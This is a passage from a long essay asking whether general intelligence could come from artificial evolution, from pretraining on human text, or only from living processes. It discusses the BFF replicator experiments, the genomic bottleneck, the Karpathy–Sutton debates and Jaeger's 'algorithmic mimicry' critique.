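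Avida also relied on design, since its researchers wrote the first replicator by hand. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, a team at Google and the University of Chicago, tried to do without that step. They filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a minimal language they called BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. They move two pointers, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, add or subtract one, and make loops. In each round, or epoch, the system picks pairs at random, joins each pair into one strip of 128 bytes, runs the strip as a single program, and cuts it in half again. Code and data share the same strip, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. Nobody scores the programs, and the system never adds or removes one.

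At first, most pairings do little. But if a program happens to copy itself over its partner, both copies can then do the same to other partners, and so on until copies fill the soup. The researchers detected these takeovers by compressing the soup's contents, because many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes.

Replicators took over in 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. They were seldom there from the start, since they took over within 128 epochs in only three of 1,000 shorter runs. A takeover can happen that quickly, because when the researchers planted a single hand-written replicator, it took over in 22 percent of runs of that length. When they turned off random mutation and fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, takeovers rose slightly, to about 50 percent. They concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

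Whether replicators take over depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth that allows a one-byte replicator, they took over in nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the team never saw a takeover. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write by hand was 60 bytes, which may be too long to arise by chance.

Two members of the team later helped revise the main conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests whether an individual program can replicate, without waiting for a takeover. On average, the soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million tested programs, while random sampling took 29 million with purely random bytes. But random sampling needed only 450,000 when they drew half the bytes from the instructions. When they added one more useful byte value to the favoured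 group, it needed 94,000. That is about 53 times fewer than the soup, although the paper gives the factor as roughly 25.

A fresh random program changes far more bytes than an interaction in the soup does, so they also tried mutating existing programs a little at a time. With their best mix of bytes and one byte in 200 changing per round, the search took 1.9 million programs and still beat the soup. With an even mix of all byte values, it took 950 million. Interaction therefore searches much better than untuned mutation, but worse than mutation tuned by people who know what a replicator needs. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that John Koza had already found self-replicating programs in the language Lisp by random search.

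Interaction is still necessary after a replicator appears, because a replicator that never meets another program can't spread. The later work therefore doesn't overturn one important finding of the 2024 experiment, that selection can begin in a computer without a programmed replicator or a score. But finding the first replicators in BFF takes little computation, and the soup isn't an especially good way to find them.

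Barricelli would have explained the takeovers by symbiosis. He believed that reproduction and mutation weren't enough to start an evolutionary process, and that the first organisms formed when simpler replicators joined. Something similar happened later, when free-living bacteria moved into other cells and their descendants became mitochondria. Joining also multiplies the possible variations, since *n* elements with two forms each can make 2ⁿ different organisms. Ashford and colleagues, who worked together at a 2026 workshop in Copenhagen, rebuilt his one-dimensional worlds and made the two-dimensional version that he had only speculated about. There, scattered numbers organized themselves into dense fields of patterns that repeated and spread. The work is preliminary, and it gives better evidence that the patterns form than of what they can do.

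In BFF, at least, the idea poorly explains how replicators first appear. Knierim and colleagues tracked every case in which a program copied together bytes that had never been copied together before, and cancelled interactions that built too many such combinations on top of one another. Replicators still appeared, and as long as some copying was allowed, they appeared at most somewhat later. But the restriction stopped them from taking over the soup.

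### From replicators to minds

A program can copy itself without having a mind. One of the BFF replicators, for example, copies itself with a short loop of instructions and neither learns nor solves any other problem. Selection for copying doesn't obviously favor replicators that do more. In some of the Forth experiments, very short replicators emerged and then hardly changed. In Barricelli's larger runs, of up to 5,000 generations, one simple organism took over and the world began to repeat itself. He claimed that using different collision rules in different regions solved this. EQU is a more impressive result, but a program that performs it is still executing a fixed function.

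Clune replies that life on Earth also began with mindless replicators, which eventually led to human minds. An observer of the first few hundred million years would have had little reason to predict brains. This is a fair answer to the claim that starting with replicators rules out intelligence, but it is a poor reason to expect intelligence from any particular soup. Replicators were only one of the conditions on the early Earth, and Clune acknowledges that we don't know all of the ingredients that mattered or how to reproduce them in simplified form.

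Barricelli replied more practically that "we must give the genes some toy bricks to play with", and he had his organisms play a strategy game called TacTix whenever two of them competed for the same place. The numbers that made up each organism encoded its moves, and the winner reproduced. The organisms played better over the generations. Avida's rewards for logic similarly make reproduction depend on a skill.

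This reconnects selection to problem-solving, but it also means that an experimenter is again picking the problem. Clune points out that a program practicing against itself in Go or virtual soccer will never learn to drive or write poetry, because nothing in those worlds requires it. To lead from replicators to general intelligence, a world would have to keep supplying new problems, each solvable by something that had solved an earlier one. Artificial worlds have so far tended to run out of such problems. Evolution on Earth didn't, but it had a whole planet to work with, and Clune hopes to find the few features that kept it going and reproduce them in a smaller system.

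## The view that training on human data replaces evolution

Most AI developers train their networks on text by people who already live in a world that keeps supplying new problems, rather than trying to build such a world. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, defended this practice in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Andrej Karpathy*.

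Karpathy's example was a zebra, which can run after its mother within minutes of birth. It has had no time to learn this by trial and error, so evolution must have built most of the skill in. He said DNA somehow encodes the strengths of the connections in the zebra's brain, but he didn't know how it does this or how to rerun the evolution that produced them. A useful machine therefore needs another way to avoid starting from nothing, and he thinks pretraining provides it. By learning to predict documents from the internet, a network acquires a lot of knowledge and ability before it has any tasks of its own. He called this "crappy evolution" and expected it to produce a different kind of intelligence from an animal's. He said we are building ghosts, because the results are entirely digital and imitate people.

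Karpathy had once tried to do without pretraining. On OpenAI's Universe project, he worked on an agent that would operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and found rewards too rarely to learn. The Avida populations that were rewarded only for EQU failed for much the same reason, because they too got no credit for partial progress. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model that has already learned a great deal about web pages from text, which makes the first successes likely enough to learn from. This is good evidence that a learner needs a starting point, and animals get theirs from evolution, but it doesn't follow that pretraining and evolution provide the same thing.

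### Knowledge, or a way of acquiring it

Patel doubted that pretraining does the same job as evolution. He pointed out that a pretrained network's parameters are the finished brain, whereas a sperm and an egg contain no brain at all. The brain has to grow, and DNA is too small to describe every synapse, or junction between neurons. He concluded that evolution produced the algorithm animals use to learn during their lives, and that animals acquire the knowledge themselves. If pretraining supplies that knowledge directly, it does a different job from evolution.

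Karpathy agreed that DNA must encode learning algorithms, but he thinks pretraining produces those too. A network learning to predict text picks up facts and also forms internal procedures for continuing patterns. These procedures make in-context learning possible, which means that a model shown a few examples of a new task in its prompt can often do the next one without any change to its parameters. Karpathy recalled an experiment in which researchers trained a network on lists of points that lay on a line. The network learned to take several pairs of *x* and *y*, followed by a new *x*, and supply the right *y*. This is linear regression, which a programmer can carry out by gradient descent, and the researchers found signs of something like gradient descent in the network's calculations.

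So training can teach a network a method of learning as well as facts, which makes the contrast between knowledge and algorithm less sharp. Patel allowed that pretraining might teach a model how to learn. It is harder to tell how far this goes in a large language model, because the network in the experiment was trained on regression, and Karpathy said he didn't know how in-context learning works in general.

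Karpathy would like to keep the procedures and discard most of the facts, and he calls what remains a cognitive core. He suspects that models rely too heavily on what they have memorized. When he wrote a small chatbot program in the autumn of 2025, he replaced a standard routine for coordinating eight processors with his own, and coding models kept suggesting that he put the standard one back. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, predicts that the cognitive core won't work, because knowledge is part of thinking. He thinks a version of himself with the same raw ability but far less knowledge would be rather dim in practice. Neither man has an experiment that separates intelligence from knowledge, and one programmer's trouble with models that have since been replaced isn't enough to settle the question.

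Mowshowitz also disagrees with Patel about evolution. He thinks it does provide knowledge, or at least the seeds of particular kinds of knowledge, in remarkably few bits. The zebra example seems to support his view.

### What fits in a genome

A rough calculation supports Patel's claim that DNA has no room for a brain. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Recording which of the four bases is at each position takes 2 bits, so the whole sequence takes 6.2 billion bits, or just under 0.8 gigabytes. (The three gigabytes he cited on the podcast is roughly what you get by using a whole byte for each base.) A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Specifying which neuron a synapse leads to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so specifying this for all the synapses takes about 460 terabytes. That is some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it doesn't include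 the strength of each connection.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put the figure at about 260 terabytes for the cortex, the brain's outer layer, alone. They also describe the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose genome, unlike a person's, could list the animal's neural wiring in full. The worm's genome could carry about 200 million bits, while a table of every possible connection among its 302 neurons needs only about 90,000 bits, or a few times that if it includes the strengths of the connections.

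The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, a co-author of that paper, calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He and his colleagues conclude that the genome stores rules for wiring a brain instead of the wiring itself. For example, a rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours can wire a grid of any size. Other rules guide a growing nerve fibre to its target by the molecules on the target's surface, or repeat the same small circuit across a whole region. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), from Zador's laboratory, contrasts development by rules with a look-up table, which would need an entry for every connection.

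Patel is therefore right that the genome can't encode a finished human brain, but this doesn't mean that it encodes only a learning algorithm. The genome's 0.8 gigabytes is tiny compared with a wiring diagram, but it could hold the text of more than a thousand novels. Although much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, even a small part of it could encode many instincts if they can be expressed as rules.

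Pretraining severely compresses text into a network's parameters, whereas a genome is a severe compression of the network it builds. Patel used the example of the language model Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 180 times as much as the human genome. He calculated that the model stores about 0.07 bits for each token (a word or part of one) in its training text. Pretraining doesn't require the network itself to have a description as small as a genome, and Zador and his colleagues suspected that such a requirement might be an advantage.

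### An artificial genome

Simple wiring rules produce repetitive circuits well, but a spider that builds webs or a rat that fears the smell of foxes needs more specific circuits. Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules could specify a network with a particular skill. They used one neural network as the brain and a much smaller one as its genome. Each neuron in the brain network had a label, a string of zeros and ones. The genome network calculated the strength of the connection between two neurons from their labels, so running it on every pair produced all the connections in the brain network.

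The researchers trained the two networks in turn. The brain network practised its task for a few steps. The genome network then learned to reproduce the resulting connection strengths as well as its small size allowed, and its output became the starting point for the next brain network. After many rounds, they tested a newly built brain network, before it had practised, on images kept out of the training.

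| Task | How many times smaller the genome network was | Accuracy before any practice | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 322 | 94% | about 98% |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 1,038 | 79% | about 98% |
| Sorting colour photographs into ten categories | 92 | 76% | 89% |

A network with random connections gets about 10 percent right on either task. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths in the first of these digit networks, its accuracy also fell to chance. The genome network had therefore captured where the strong and weak connections belong, not just how common each strength is.

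Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that the bottleneck would also preserve whatever was most widely useful, but a genome network trained on digits slightly slowed learning to recognize pictures of clothing. The colour photographs worked better. A network that had already learned to sort them could learn to read house numbers in one pass through the training images instead of about 20, and a network built from the compressed genome did just as well with 92 times fewer transferred parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first of the nine layers, the compressed version reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. But transferring the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, presumably because those layers were specialized for the photographs.

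The same method also helped a simulated cheetah rewarded for moving forward fast. Ordinary training often led it to tumble on its head or slide on its back. Networks that started from a compressed genome, only about five times smaller in this case, made it run in the conventional way. When the researchers made gravity 50 percent stronger, these networks did badly at first, but they adapted much sooner than direct copies of the uncompressed network, which first had to unlearn those ways of moving.

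These experiments support Mowshowitz against Patel, because the artificial genome passed on mostly skill. On the photographs, the compressed networks started out ahead and then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same accuracy. But the experimenters had fixed gradient descent as the learning algorithm, so evolution couldn't have supplied a better one here, even if it does in nature.

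The experiments are less informative about how a real genome comes to contain such rules. For speed, the researchers used gradient descent for the slow outer loop as well as for learning. Each new genome also copied what the previous brain had learned, which animals can't do, and Shuvaev and colleagues call this biologically unrealistic. The compression was a few hundred or a few thousand times, far short of the several hundred thousand that a human brain requires. Under their scheme, the smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so a tiny genome could specify an enormous network, but this doesn't show that the network would do anything useful.

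If genomes can carry skills, the helplessness of human babies is puzzling. In a simple model of survival by Shuvaev and colleagues, within several dozen generations animals born with a skill completely replaced those that had to learn it. The researchers note that this doesn't explain why mammals are helpless for so long. Karpathy suggested to Patel that where the environment changes too fast for evolution to build in the right behaviour, animals do better if they can work things out after birth. Patel, crediting the writer Gwern, added that the conditions for this are narrow, since a skill has to matter enough to be worth learning, but not so much, or so constantly, that evolution encodes it in DNA.

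### Training as a single lifetime

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope rejects the comparison between training and evolution altogether. He was arguing against the forecast that AI will make a sudden leap in ability because our ancestors did, but his reasons apply here too.

In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and selection keeps only a slight change in the mix of genes. Pope assumes, conservatively in his view, that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Human culture was so powerful because it saved some of this learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 reaches the next generation, he calculates, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution does. The calculation depends on one update in a brain being worth at least as much as one generation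 of selection, which nobody has measured, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing the conclusion.

AI developers put most of their computation into one large network and keep the result. They don't start millions of small networks, let each learn for a lifetime, make one small adjustment to the design and delete them all. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and Pope doubts that it spent as much computation tuning GPT-4's design and training as it did on the final run. He also mentions an automated method with two nested loops, which spent 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner loop as on the outer one. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

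On this view, training resembles one very long lifetime, and the text serves as culture. A language model begins with the records of thousands of years, so a culture doesn't have to develop first, as it did for people. When Patel suggested this to Karpathy, Karpathy partly agreed. He said that models consumed human culture but had none of their own, since they didn't write books for one another or keep a growing store of notes.

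Pope and Karpathy can both be right, because Karpathy is describing the role of pretraining, which is to provide a starting point for later learning. Pope is describing how pretraining works, which is much more like learning than like selection. But if training corresponds to an animal's lifetime, something else must have designed the learner, as evolution designs the animal.

For language models, researchers designed the learner. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told Patel that nothing in gradient descent makes a network apply what it has learned sensibly to new cases. When networks do this well, he said, it is because people kept adjusting them until they did. Karpathy measured the effect of such adjustments by rebuilding a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. Thirty-three years of better algorithms halved its error rate, and further gains required ten times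 as much data and longer training. Like Turing's experimenter, researchers can look for the cause of a failure and fix it, so they need far fewer trials than selection does. Selection gets very little information from each trial, only how well the finished learner performed, so it is slow to produce a complicated design. "Training on human data replaces evolution" therefore covers two substitutions. Text replaces much of the knowledge that animals inherit or people pick up from their culture, and engineers replace selection in designing the learner.

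### Learning from people or from experience

Richard Sutton thinks human text is the wrong place to start. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, sees what happens and changes its behaviour to earn more reward. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that a language model instead learns what a person did in a given situation. He denies that mimicking people, who have a model of the world, gives the language model one of its own. He doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right or wrong thing to say, so the model's supposed prior knowledge isn't knowledge of anything.

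Patel replied that predicting trillions of words seems to require a model of the world. He added that developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve mathematical problems, which gives them a goal, and that one such model had earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a program can calculate the consequences of a mathematical assumption, but has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world.

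Sutton goes too far when he says these models only predict what people would say. A lot of human text records what happened in experiments, accidents and court cases, and a network can't predict that text well without also predicting events. His point about what the text leaves out is stronger. People chose what to record, and they seldom wrote down what every reader could take for granted, such as how hard to pull on a door.

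Sutton's alternative starts with animals. He told Patel that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is only a veneer on top. Squirrels don't go to school, and no one gives them examples of the right way to move their muscles. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted this but still considered imitation a small addition to trial and error.

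Zador also wants AI to start with animals, and has proposed mouse-level AI as a goal, but for almost the opposite reason. He argues that animals are no better at learning than machines and rely instead on innate structure. Karpathy's zebra example supports Zador. An agent that learned everything from its own experience would be remarkable, but it wouldn't be much like an animal, because animals are born with structure that evolution selected in their ancestors.

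Sutton has better evidence in the history of AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods built on human knowledge do well at first and then lose to methods that improve as computing power grows. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, learned partly from human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and was stronger. But Go is an unusually favourable case. The programmers knew exactly how each move changes the board, so the program could play as many perfectly realistic games as time allowed, whereas no one can write down the rules of the physical world as precisely.

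By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, both were more generous to language models. Sutton called them an amazing scientific breakthrough that accounts for perhaps a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. He now considers them a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they used enormous computing power but will eventually run out of human text. He also said that prior knowledge and learning should work together. Javed accepted any amount of pretraining, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards.

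This leaves them much less to disagree about with Karpathy, who also treats pretraining as preparation for reinforcement learning. The main remaining disagreement is about where the next data will come from. Many companies hope to go beyond human text with synthetic data, which programs generate. Sutton called this "a big mistake". He and Javed believe that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulation, not least because it contains so many other agents, a view they call the big world hypothesis. Javed's example was a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Experts would first have to work out what data such a drone needs, and if they could, the drone would be learning from human knowledge again.

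Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some companies have trained self-driving cars mostly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers must have corrected the simulator whenever they found it differed from the road, and that an agent should learn to do this itself. That fairly describes what a general learner would have to do, but the cars also show that an imperfect simulation can be good enough for a particular task if people maintain it.

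Like Karpathy, Sutton doesn't want to rerun evolution. At Oak Lab, people will design the learning algorithm. Once one robot has learned something, he expects its owners to copy what it learned into later robots, which can continue from there. Those robots would have much less to learn for themselves than children, who each have to start from the beginning.

### Learning after training

Whether pretraining can adequately replace what evolution gave us depends partly on how well the trained model handles situations its training didn't cover. Sutton objects that a language model's parameters stop changing when people start to use it. A person who starts a new job, by contrast, learns about its particular customers and problems, which nobody could have fully taught her in advance.

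A model can still learn from what is in its prompt. Patel compared the 0.07 bits per token that Llama 3 retains from training with the 320 kilobytes of working memory it uses for each token in a prompt, which is about 35 million times as much. The comparison exaggerates the difference in learning, because a token carries at most about 17 bits and the 320 kilobytes measure the space the model has for processing it. That space still helps explain why a model answers questions about a chapter much better when the chapter is in the prompt. Karpathy likens the prompt to working memory and the parameters to a hazy recollection of something one read a year ago. People somehow turn what is in working memory into longer-term memory, perhaps while they sleep, and he said that language models had no equivalent.

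A network that keeps adjusting its parameters on one new example at a time tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the makers of the code editor Cursor avoid this by collecting data from many users and updating their autocomplete model on the whole batch. This works for what the users have in common, but not for teaching one user's copy something that no one else needs.

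Sutton says the problem is "totally curable". He would give every parameter its own rate of change and have the system learn these rates, so that most parameters barely move when something new comes along. He would also keep supplying the network with random connections. Ordinary training has them only at the start, and their variety gradually gets used up. His method, continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random connections, and gradient descent tests whether they are useful. He describes this as generating and testing, which is close to variation and selection, though it happens inside a single learner and not across a population. If he is right that gradient descent needs this random novelty to go on learning, researchers will have to bring back a part of evolution's method that they had hoped to do without. But when he and Javed spoke, they were still hoping to build a large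 system that learns this way over the next couple of years. Javed also thought that nobody could simply apply the method to an existing language model, which would have to learn again from the beginning.

### Intelligence from text that minds wrote

If pretraining, with some further learning from experience, produced machines that could learn anything a person can, Karpathy would be right about the practical question, since engineers could build an intelligent machine without repeating evolution. But the machines would still be poor evidence about how intelligence first arises, because they would have learned from people who were already intelligent, just as a child learns to speak from parents who already have a language.

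Karpathy's own account makes it hard to believe that the text supplies only facts while gradient descent creates the intelligence. He thinks that networks form their problem-solving procedures by picking up on patterns in what people have written. Many of those patterns are there because people were reasoning when they wrote. You can often see the steps of an argument in the text, or how a programmer broke a problem down in the code. A network that learns to continue such text gets many worked examples of thinking, which natural selection never had.

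AlphaZero is a better precedent for intelligence without human examples, but it learned only board games, and people supplied the rules and designed the learner. A more informative experiment would train an agent on nothing a mind had produced, perhaps only on its own sensations and the results of its actions, and see whether it became generally intelligent. Sutton's plan comes closest to this, although Javed expects agents to study human culture as part of their experience. If an agent succeeded without any culture, it would show that a well-designed learner can become generally intelligent without human text. But people would still have designed that learner, whereas natural selection had to produce one without a designer.

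## The view that intelligence depends on a living, physical process

Karpathy and Sutton disagree about what a machine should learn from, but both expect it to be a computer program. Some biologists and philosophers think no such program can become generally intelligent, however it learns or evolves. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue this in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* because they believe even bacteria can discover new opportunities in their surroundings, while algorithms can't. They don't appeal to a vital force, and Jaeger accepts that organisms obey the laws of physics.

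Their standard for intelligence is higher than Legg and Hutter's. Their list of requirements, taken from Herbert Roitblat, includes reasoning, solving problems and learning, which they agree computers are getting very good at. It also includes common sense, coping with ambiguity, representing knowledge in new ways, and setting one's own goals. The last requirement excludes even a program that is brilliant at pursuing goals other people gave it, so the disagreement is partly about the word "intelligence" and partly about what programs can do.

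### How things come to matter to a cell

The argument starts with how a living cell keeps itself going. Its metabolism makes proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shapes, which they do only in tightly controlled chemical conditions. The cell's membrane maintains those conditions by controlling which substances pass through, and it is made of fats and proteins that the metabolism produced. Each part therefore depends on the others to produce or maintain it. Biologists in this tradition call this arrangement organizational closure and call a system that makes itself this way autopoietic.

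A candle flame and a cell both last only while energy flows through them, but the cell also builds the parts that channel the energy, and it dies if it stops building them. Roli and colleagues argue that some things are therefore good or bad for the cell by a standard that nobody set. They call a bacterium an agent because it acts for its own sake when it swims towards food and away from poison. They locate "the transition from matter to mattering" here, though they don't suppose that the bacterium thinks.

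AI researchers use the word "agent" more loosely. A standard textbook applies it to anything that perceives through sensors and acts through effectors, which would include a thermostat. Roli and colleagues object that the designer chooses such a system's goals and that its inputs entirely determine its outputs, so no action comes from "the historicity of internal organization". A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, replied that this phrase seems to mean memory, which language models have in their parameters and prompts. That is a fair reply to the phrase, but on this view goals come from needs, and a model can have a great deal of memory without needing anything.

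### The uses of an engine block

An affordance is something, helpful or harmful, that an agent's surroundings offer it. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the idea in the 1960s. A step affords climbing, for instance, and a locked door stops you from going in. People find new affordances when they improvise. A screwdriver made for turning screws can also open paint tins, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows.

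Roli and colleagues work through the case of an engine block. Its makers designed it to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders, or crack a coconut on one of its corners. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an engine block in advance. They depend on what someone wants, what she can do and what else is around, and all of these keep changing, partly because each new use makes others possible.
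2. You can't deduce one use from another. A paperweight has to be heavy, whereas cracking coconuts takes a hard, sharp corner. A program that kept improving engine blocks as paperweights would never arrive at coconuts.
3. A program starts with a fixed stock of objects, properties and operations, which Roli and colleagues call its ontology. Whatever it finds has to follow from that stock.
4. A program can therefore find only the uses that its stock already implies. Organisms can find others, so no algorithm can do everything that organisms do.

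A planning program could work out the coconut trick if its programmers told it that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that breakable things break when they hit them, and that coconuts are breakable. But then the programmers would already have made the discovery. Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to Lego bricks, which fit together in an enormous number of ways, but only in ways their studs allow. Once you add sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can say in advance what will count as a part or a joint.

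They don't think a body would help. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut using only the engine block. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and detect that it is hard, or that it slides to the left when pushed, but it can't tell which of these facts will be useful. If the solution takes several steps, the robot gets no sign of progress until the coconut breaks. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU failed because they, too, got no partial credit.

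The same difficulty applies to animals, however. Caledonian crows solve multi-step problems with improvised tools, and Roli and colleagues attribute this to semiosis, the making of meaning. That term names the ability but doesn't explain how a crow gets from one step to the next. Until someone explains this, we can't tell whether a program could do it the same way.

### Algorithmic mimicry

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) extends the argument to language models. Jaeger would rename the field "algorithmic mimicry" because he thinks its programs imitate the results of intelligence without being intelligent. He accepts that the imitation can be excellent. Programs beat people at chess, scheduling and long proofs, and he expects them to do so at other tasks that people can define precisely. But people choose the goal, arrange the data and decide what counts as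 success.

He adds that computers and cells have opposite designs. Engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can, so that one machine can run any program. A cell has no such division. Its DNA specifies the order of the amino acids in an enzyme, but not how the chain folds, which depends on the chemistry inside the cell. The folded enzymes read and copy the DNA. In a Turing machine, the idealized computer that can run any algorithm, a head reads symbols from a tape. For it to work like a cell, the symbols would have to help build the head.

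You can also store a program, delete it and load it again, and it will run exactly as before. It does no work to keep existing, so Jaeger thinks it has nothing at stake. To become an agent, he argues, it would have to build its own hardware for its own purposes. This would require a kind of computing that nobody knows how to design and materials far more adaptable than today's. He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biology laboratory.

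In February 2026 Jaeger presented the argument at a symposium on brain implants at the Medical University of Vienna. His talk, published as *The Cyborg Myth*, criticized the assumptions behind using such technology to extend human life, possibly forever. The podcast Brain Inspired summarizes his argument as the claim that we can't seamlessly replace ourselves with machine parts over time. This directly contradicts Dennett's substrate neutrality, at least as applied to people.

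### Finding the problem before solving it

A program that solves problems needs a starting point, a goal and a set of permitted moves. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) ask who provides them. Co-author John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist, had earlier worked on what they call relevance realization, the ability to pick out the few features of a situation that matter. The paper extends the idea from people to all living things. What is relevant depends on both the organism and its surroundings. For example, a paramecium and a porpoise both live in water, but the tiny paramecium has to drill through it as if it were syrup, while the porpoise hardly notices that water is sticky and has to deal with how it flows.

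Roli and colleagues give a human example, a riddle that looks like algebra but is hard to solve that way. To find the simple solution, you have to stop seeing the digits as numbers and count the closed loops in their shapes, so an 8 counts as two and a 6 as one.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can determine what is relevant in general. A program could search for the best way to frame a problem, but that search would need its own frame, with a goal and a set of options. Choosing that frame would require another search, and so on. Rules of thumb don't end the regress, because you have to recognize what kind of situation you are in before you can choose a rule. They conclude that relevance realization comes before any formal problem solving and can't itself be an algorithm.

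This does show that nobody can start without a frame, but an organism doesn't have to choose its first one. A bacterium inherits receptors that respond to certain chemicals because its ancestors survived with them, so the regress ends without anyone having solved a problem about relevance. A program can also start with a frame that people or artificial evolution gave it, and revise it when it works badly. The paper's own account of how organisms manage is quite close to this. It compares the process to natural selection, with competition between strategies such as exploring new options and exploiting what one already has. The paper acknowledges that existing theories of this kind are computational, but objects that they don't explain where an organism's goals come from.

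### Three claims about a simulation of life

Someone who accepts these arguments might draw any of three conclusions about rerunning evolution inside a computer:

- Evolution is not computable, so no program could do everything that living things do.
- Evolution is computable, but no simulation that anyone could afford would capture enough of it.
- A simulation could reproduce everything organisms do, but nothing in it would be an agent.

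Roli and colleagues assert that evolution is not computable. They argue that organisms behave in some ways that no Turing machine can, so artificial evolution will never be as inventive as life. This is the boldest of the three claims. If true, it would rule out the first two shortcuts, rerunning evolution faster and engineering a better version of it.

The most serious objection to this view is that, as far as anyone knows, a computer with enough time and memory could approximate the physics of a cell to any desired accuracy. Nobody has proved this for all of physics, but nothing known about cells gives a reason to doubt it. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person, an engine block and a coconut should then include the person discovering that the block can crack the coconut. The programmers would enter the block's shape and material, without having to list its uses, and the simulation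 would calculate what happens when something hits it.

Jaeger and colleagues answer that approximating a process with a computer doesn't make the process a computation. They say that thinking otherwise confuses a model with the thing it models. Turing's theory described what a person does when calculating by rote and wasn't meant as a theory of the physical world. They also point out that physical processes are not obviously made of discrete steps and are seldom as deterministic as algorithms.

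Proponents of this view are right that a process that can be simulated need not be a computation, but the objection only requires that a computer can approximate evolution. Continuity and chance make it impossible to predict one organism's exact future, because small errors grow. But a simulated rerun of evolution only has to produce a history that could have happened, just as a climate model produces realistic storms on days when there weren't any.

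Jaeger also argues that the laws of physics don't fully determine what an organism does, because the organism builds its own constraints and these have a history. But the constraints are enzymes, membranes and other arrangements of matter, so a detailed enough simulation would include them. It would miss their effects only if they moved atoms in ways that physics doesn't allow, and Jaeger says organisms break no physical laws.

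### Whether anyone has to list the uses

One weakness of the engine-block argument is that a fixed set of instructions can produce things nobody listed. In the BFF experiment, programmers supplied ten instructions and no fitness score, yet programs that copied themselves appeared. Roli and colleagues anticipated such examples and reply that a program can surprise us and still be an algorithm, and that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them.

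This reply is correct, but it undermines their argument. If nobody can list in advance everything that some programs will do, then our inability to do so for an organism is not evidence that algorithms cannot reproduce it. They could insist that whatever happened in BFF was already implicit in its rules, but that is true only in the sense that using an engine block to crack coconuts was already implicit in the block's physics.

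In principle, a computer could even list the uses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 words, and they include every use that anyone could describe at that length. Finding the useful strings is a very difficult search problem because nearly all of them are nonsense, but people don't solve it by going through all the possibilities either.

Roli and colleagues also draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. They credit him with a proof that an organization like a cell's "has no largest model", which means that any formal model will leave out some of its behaviour. They compare this to Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently rich system of arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. But they also say that a computer can reproduce many of an organism's behaviours, perhaps most, and that one can always extend a model to include a behaviour it missed. So the result,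 as they describe it, rules out a finished model of the organism, but organisms don't have finished models of the world either, and the result still allows for a program that keeps extending its own model when something unexpected happens.

Trained networks are the nearest thing to such a program. They form categories that nobody wrote down, and language models now handle more kinds of requests than their developers could ever have listed. Roli and colleagues reply that the designers still choose the data, the learning algorithm and, above all, the measure of success. This is true, but the fact that designers set the goal doesn't show that a network can't find a new way to reach it. The robot with the coconut was supposed to be unable to do this.

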